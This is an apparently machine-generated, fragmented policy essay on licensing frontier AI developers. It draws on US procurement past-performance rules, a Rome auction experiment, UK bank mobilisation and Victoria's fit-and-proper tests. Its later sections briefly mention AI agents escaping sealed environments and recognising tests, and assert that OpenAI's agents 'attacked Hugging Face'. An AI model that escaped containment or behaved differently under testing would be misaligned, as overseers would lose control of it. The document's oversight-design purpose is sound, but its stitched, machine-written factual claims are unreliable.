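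Under an act of Congress, a bidder without a known history "may not be evaluated favorably or unfavorably" on past performance, according to the text in FindLaw's *Policy regarding consideration of contractor past performance*. Buyers must also decide whether a bidder is fit to hold a contract. A 1995 regulation on GovInfo barred them from passing or failing anyone at that stage solely for lacking a relevant history, with some exceptions. Evaluators can also consider the records of a new firm's key staff, its main subcontractors and any company it grew out of. This lets a start-up point to its engineers' experience and makes it harder for an old firm to escape a bad record by changing its name.

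In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to cut the FAR back to what statutes or sound buying require. Koses (2025), in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 15*, told buyers at the General Services Administration that the new text moved and substantially revised the section on evaluating proposals, which had contained the neutral rating. Those buyers began using the new text that November, and the Pentagon followed in March 2026. But an executive order cannot repeal an act of Congress, and Civic Source's *Policy regarding consideration of contractor past performance* still showed the past-performance statute as current in late March 2026. In June the White House budget office announced the first of three sets of proposed rules to put the rewrite into effect formally (OMB, 2026).

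The rewrite weakened the position of firms with bad records. Buyers who negotiated with bidders used to have to let them respond to damaging reports they had not yet had a chance to answer. The new text, reproduced in Edwards's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of FAR Part 15*, lets buyers decide whether to do this, and a buyer who hears from one bidder need not hear from the others. George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) describes a general shift from "shall" to "may". The aerospace manufacturers' association, AIA, asked officials to restore the requirement. An AI authority that copied the new version could refuse a developer a license because of an accusation the developer never had a chance to answer.

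### Why neutral can still lose

When firms compete for a single contract, a neutral rating puts a newcomer at a disadvantage against any rival with a good rating. Suppose a newcomer bids $9.5 million and a company with an exceptional record bids $10 million for the same work. The buyer may decide that the record is worth the extra $500,000. The newcomer would then lose because it has no record, even though the buyer did not mark it down.

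The rule works best where buyers choose the lowest-priced acceptable bidder. In such contests, officials must rate a firm without a record as acceptable, according to a decision in Wifcon's *FAR 15.305 (a)(2)*, a digest of rulings on bidders' protests. The agency in that case had dropped past performance from the evaluation, partly for this reason, and the protest failed.

A licence is more like the second kind of contest. If every applicant that reaches the pass mark gets one, a newcomer does not have to beat OpenAI. The objection applies again if the government limits the number of licences or the supply of computing power, because applicants would then be competing with one another.

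### An experiment with starting scores

US senators have worried that scoring bidders on past performance keeps small and new firms out of government work. In 2011, GAO examined dozens of purchases and found only one in which bidders lacked relevant past performance. Firms without a record may not have been bidding, or most new firms may have had enough related work to count. European regulators also worried about entry, and until recently EU law largely barred public buyers from using track records to compare bids.

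To test this fear, Butler, Carbone and colleagues (2020), in *Past Performance and Entry in Procurement*, had 243 people in Rome play suppliers. Each group of three had two established firms and one possible newcomer, and went through three auctions in a row. The lowest bidder won and then chose whether to deliver high quality, which cost €2, or low quality, which cost an established firm €1.50. The newcomer could join only the third auction. It could produce low quality for about 13 cents, which made it by far the most efficient supplier, but it received a guaranteed €1 if it stayed out.

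One version of the game had no reward for past quality. In the other three, an established firm that delivered high quality in one auction was paid double its bid if it won the next. These three versions gave the newcomer different starting scores. A winning newcomer was paid only its bid with the lowest score, one and a half times its bid with the middle score, and double its bid with the top score.

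The newcomer's starting score affected whether entry was worthwhile. An established firm with the bonus could bid 75 cents, collect €1.50 and cover the cost of low quality, so the newcomer had to bid 74 cents to beat it. The newcomer would get €1 for staying out. Winning at 74 cents would earn it a profit of about 62 cents with the lowest score, almost exactly €1 with the middle score and about €1.36 with the top score.

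| Version | Newcomers that entered | Winners that delivered high quality | Average payment per auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for past quality | 61% | 11% | €1.90 |
| Newcomer starts with the lowest score | 42% | 51% | €2.08 |
| Newcomer starts with the middle score | 69% | 48% | €1.98 |
| Newcomer starts with the top score | 67% | 49% | €2.14 |

Rewarding past quality made high quality more than four times as common, whatever score the newcomer started with. The rises in entry to 69 and 67 per cent were statistically significant, but the fall to 42 per cent was not, and it comes from only two sessions. The middle score looks like the best bargain, since the buyer paid about 4 per cent more than with no reward, a difference that could be due to chance.

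*Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini, 2016) provides some support from outside the laboratory. It examines a large utility company that began scoring its suppliers. Quality rose and prices did not change significantly overall. Prices fell just after the announcement, when suppliers were competing for contracts that would earn them a score, but rose once suppliers had established good reputations, apparently because a good score let incumbents charge more.

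The experiment provides stronger evidence about entry than about safety. The newcomer took part only in the last auction, so it had nothing to gain from delivering high quality, and winners in that auction did so between 6 and 17 per cent of the time. A decent starting score attracted newcomers, but the experiment didn't test whether they would have delivered high quality if later contracts had depended on it. Participants also saw immediately what quality the winner had delivered, whereas poor security at an AI developer may go unnoticed for years.

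### The people who run a bank

British regulators can judge a new bank by its managers, even though the bank itself has no record. Nobody may take up a senior post at a bank until the regulators have approved them as "fit and proper", which means honest, competent and financially sound. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, shares this work with the Financial Conduct Authority. Banks must themselves check many less senior staff whose work could cause serious harm.

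Since March 2017, a bank has had to ask for references from a person's employers over the previous six years before appointing them to such a post. Former employers that are regulated financial firms must disclose, on a standard form, any finding that the person was not fit and proper and any breach of the conduct rules that led to disciplinary action. They must disclose serious misconduct however long ago it happened. If a former employer later discovers something that would have changed the reference, it generally has to send a correction. It also may not agree in a settlement to keep such facts quiet.

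In US airline licensing, the applicant reports its managers' histories. The British system for banks also gets evidence from the managers' former employers, who no longer have a reason to flatter the applicant. They may have a reason to harm it, particularly if a manager left to start a competitor. The standard form reduces this danger by asking for findings and disciplinary action rather than opinions, but a finding can still be unfair if the employer's investigation was unfair.

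### Opening with £50,000 of deposits

Until 2013, a new British bank often had to hold extra capital because regulators were unsure about start-ups. It also had to pay for its computer systems and staff before it knew whether it would get a licence. Investors were reluctant to fund this without the licence, which regulators were reluctant to grant until the bank was ready. In March 2013 the authorities dropped most of the extra requirements and introduced a stage called mobilisation.

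A bank in mobilisation is licensed, but with a restriction, usually a £50,000 cap on total deposits. That is enough to test accounts with staff and friends. The bank normally has up to a year to raise the rest of its capital, finish its systems and fill its remaining posts. The regulators then lift the cap if they are satisfied. Monzo, an app-based bank, received its restricted licence in August 2016, and the regulators lifted the restrictions in April 2017.

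More new banks entered the market after the reforms. In 2010, Metro Bank advertised itself as the first new high-street bank in more than a century. Between 2013 and the early 2020s, regulators authorised more than 20 new banks. The reforms explain only part of this increase, because smartphones had made branches less important and investors had plenty of money for financial start-ups.

At least three of the newcomers gave up. Tandem surrendered its licence in 2017 after an investor withdrew, then returned to banking by buying Harrods Bank. Masthaven, authorised in 2016, began to leave the market in 2021. Bank North never left mobilisation, and closed in 2022 because it could not raise enough money. A fourth newcomer, Silicon Valley Bank's British arm, became a separate bank in 2022. The Bank of England had to arrange its sale to HSBC for £1 in March 2023 after the American parent collapsed.

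Bank North's closure was close to the outcome a provisional licence should produce when a newcomer fails. Its investors lost money, but it had hardly any depositors to protect. The authorities could accept more risk at entry because they expected new banks to be able to close without disrupting the financial system, and because a compensation scheme protected ordinary savers.

A trial under the £50,000 deposit cap was less useful for predicting how a bank would cope with growth. In 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority fined Starling, which got its licence in 2016, about £29 million for weak controls against financial crime. Starling had grown from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023, and had opened more than 54,000 accounts for high-risk customers after agreeing not to. The regulator fined Monzo £21 million in 2025 for similar failings. The trial could hardly have exposed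 these problems, because a bank with £50,000 in deposits has few criminals among its customers.

### When a test of the applicant is justified

The Australian state of Victoria has more than 500 kinds of licence and permit, and has tried to settle when officials should judge the applicant. Australia's High Court observed in *Australian Broadcasting Tribunal v Bond* (1990) that the phrase "fit and proper person", standing alone, "carries no precise meaning". Victoria's Department of Treasury and Finance (2025) tries to define the phrase precisely in *Guidance on Adopting Model Legislative Provisions*.

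| A test may be appropriate when | It may not be appropriate when |
|---|---|
| Objective characteristics of an applicant clearly increase the risk | Nobody can tie the risk to such characteristics |
| It suits every potential applicant | It suits only some of them |
| The burden is in proportion to the risk | A product standard or other rule could do the job |
| | It creates a barrier to entry that significantly reduces competition |
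| | Somebody can put the harm right quickly and cheaply |

Frontier AI easily meets the condition on severity. The risk scale in the Victorian Government's *Victorian Framework for Fit and Proper Tests* (2024) rates a harm that kills many people as high risk even if it is unlikely. The theft of a dangerous model would also be a harm that no one could quickly put right.

The other conditions are harder to meet. A founder's conviction for fraud or a false safety report is objective and plausibly linked to risk. Lack of experience building frontier models is objective too, but there is little evidence that experience makes a developer careful, and requiring it would keep out every newcomer. An authority could test the model to learn some of what it wants to know from the applicant's past, though the tests would not cover the security of the model's weights.

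Victoria's Department of Treasury and Finance also advises against subjective criteria such as good character, except in extreme cases such as adopting a child. Britain's bank regulators accept more subjectivity when they judge honesty and integrity. The scored "reputation" criterion in the 2024 model bill would have been even vaguer. Under Victoria's model, a regulator *must* grant permission to an applicant it finds suitable, which leaves officials much less room to keep out a company they dislike.

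### A neutral score and staff references for AI

An AI authority that scores applicants would have to decide how many points to give for a "neutral" rating. Suppose again that the record is worth 20 points out of 100 and the pass mark is 70.

| Newcomer's score for its record | What it needs on everything else |
|---|---|
| 0 out of 20 | 70 out of 80 (87.5%) |
| 10 out of 20 | 60 out of 80 (75%) |
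| Left out, with the other scores scaled up | 56 out of 80 (70%) |
| 20 out of 20 | 50 out of 80 (62.5%) |

In the Rome experiment, a starting score that was too generous cost the buyer a little money, but in licensing it would reduce safety. An established developer with a decent 16 points for its record needs 54 on everything else. A newcomer given the full 20 needs only 50, so it could get in with a worse safety plan than a developer whose conduct the authority knows. Leaving the record out of the newcomer's score avoids this, because the newcomer must then earn 70 per cent of the points for everything the authority can examine.

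Leaving the record out of a new firm's score gives a developer with a poor record a reason to close and reopen as a new company. With 4 points for its record, it needs 66 of the other 80 points, but as a new company it would need only 56. The authority would therefore have to count the record of any predecessor, as US government buyers can, and check the records of the people involved, as British banks do.

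For AI, a reference could cover proven false statements to a regulator or tester, disciplinary findings over safety or security, and decisions to release a model against the company's own rules. It could also record delays or accident reports the person was responsible for, to give careful people some credit. The law would have to override non-disparagement agreements. It would also have to protect whistleblowers, because a company might discipline someone for raising a safety concern and then report the discipline to the next employer. The person should be able to see the reference and answer it before the authority decides.

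### A provisional licence in stages

Mobilisation has one small stage, followed by a large jump in what a bank may do. The trouble at Starling and Monzo suggests that an AI authority should use several stages and inspect the firm between them. The limits below are invented.

| Stage | Largest training run | Users | What the firm must show before moving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^25 operations | 1,000 | Hired attackers cannot steal the weights, and the authority gets the same results when it repeats the firm's safety tests |
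| 2 | 10^26 operations | 100,000 | The firm notices most staged escapes by its agents and reports them on time |
| 3 | 10^27 operations | 5 million | Auditors find that safeguards and staffing have kept up with growth |
| Full licence | No fixed limit | No fixed limit | The same audits at each renewal |

Each model would still need its own test before release. The law should also require the authority to lift a limit by a deadline once the firm has met the published conditions. Otherwise a newcomer could spend years at stage 2 while officials, or the incumbents advising them, came up with more requirements. Bank North and Tandem both had financial trouble, and an AI company limited to 1,000 users would have hardly any income either.

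Delay would set a newcomer back further in AI than in banking. If each of the three stages takes six months, the newcomer waits 18 months for a full licence. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, they would be eight times larger by then, and a stage 3 limit that matched the frontier at the start would be only an eighth of the new frontier. The authority could tie the limit to the size of recent frontier runs, but it would then let newcomers train increasingly powerful models on a provisional licence.

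Computing power is also an imperfect measure of danger, as OpenAI's small but capable o1-mini showed, so the limits would need a second trigger. If a stage 1 model gave real help with a biological weapon, the firm would have to stop and meet the security conditions of a later stage, however little computing power it had used.

### What a small model can teach

A deposit cap limits the harm that regulators fear, because a bank with £50,000 of deposits can lose at most £50,000 of its depositors' money. A limit on users doesn't cap the harm from an AI model that a thief could copy, so the authority has to rely mainly on limiting the model's abilities. But the weaker the model, the less the authority learns about how the firm would handle a dangerous one.

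Suppose a careful firm has a 95 per cent chance of passing the first stage and a careless firm has a 60 per cent chance, because guarding a harmless model is easy. If the authority initially thinks a firm is equally likely to be careful or careless, a pass raises the probability that it is careful from 50 to 61 per cent. If a harder stage cut the careless firm's chance to 20 per cent and left the careful firm's unchanged, a pass would raise that probability to 83 per cent.

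The authority can make the stage harder without making the model more dangerous. It can require the firm to guard a small model as if it were a large one, then pay professionals to try to steal it. It can plant an error in a set of test results and see whether anyone reports it. It can order the firm, without warning, to pause a launch for two weeks and check that it does. These exercises test security, honesty and obedience, which depend more on the firm than on the model.

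Other things do not carry over from small models to frontier ones. A small model may be unable to recognise a test or break out of a sealed environment, so its developer gets no practice in dealing with a model that can. The developer also faces much weaker commercial pressure. Obeying an order to stop for two weeks is easy when 1,000 people use the product, but a company with millions of paying customers and a rival about to launch has far more reason to look for a way round it.

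Incumbents have this problem too. OpenAI had years of experience when its agents attacked Hugging Face. An established firm's last model is probably a better guide to its next one than a small model would be, but the problem is still a reason to inspect both established firms and newcomers at each large jump in ability.

The licensing authority could learn more about a newcomer by letting it train a powerful model in a secure data centre run by someone else. Smith's 2024 proposal would license data centres separately from developers. A licensed operator could hold the weights and control connections to the outside world, while the newcomer designed the model, ran the tests and decided how to respond to bad results. The authority would then see how the newcomer handled a dangerous model while an experienced operator could cut the power if necessary.

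The operator would have to be independent of AI developers. Microsoft, Google and Amazon run many of the largest data centres, and all three build AI models or have a stake in a company that does. Any of them could slow a competitor down by finding one more security problem, and would learn a lot about its methods. A government could run such a site, but it would need to buy enough advanced chips to train a frontier model and hire people who know how to guard the model.
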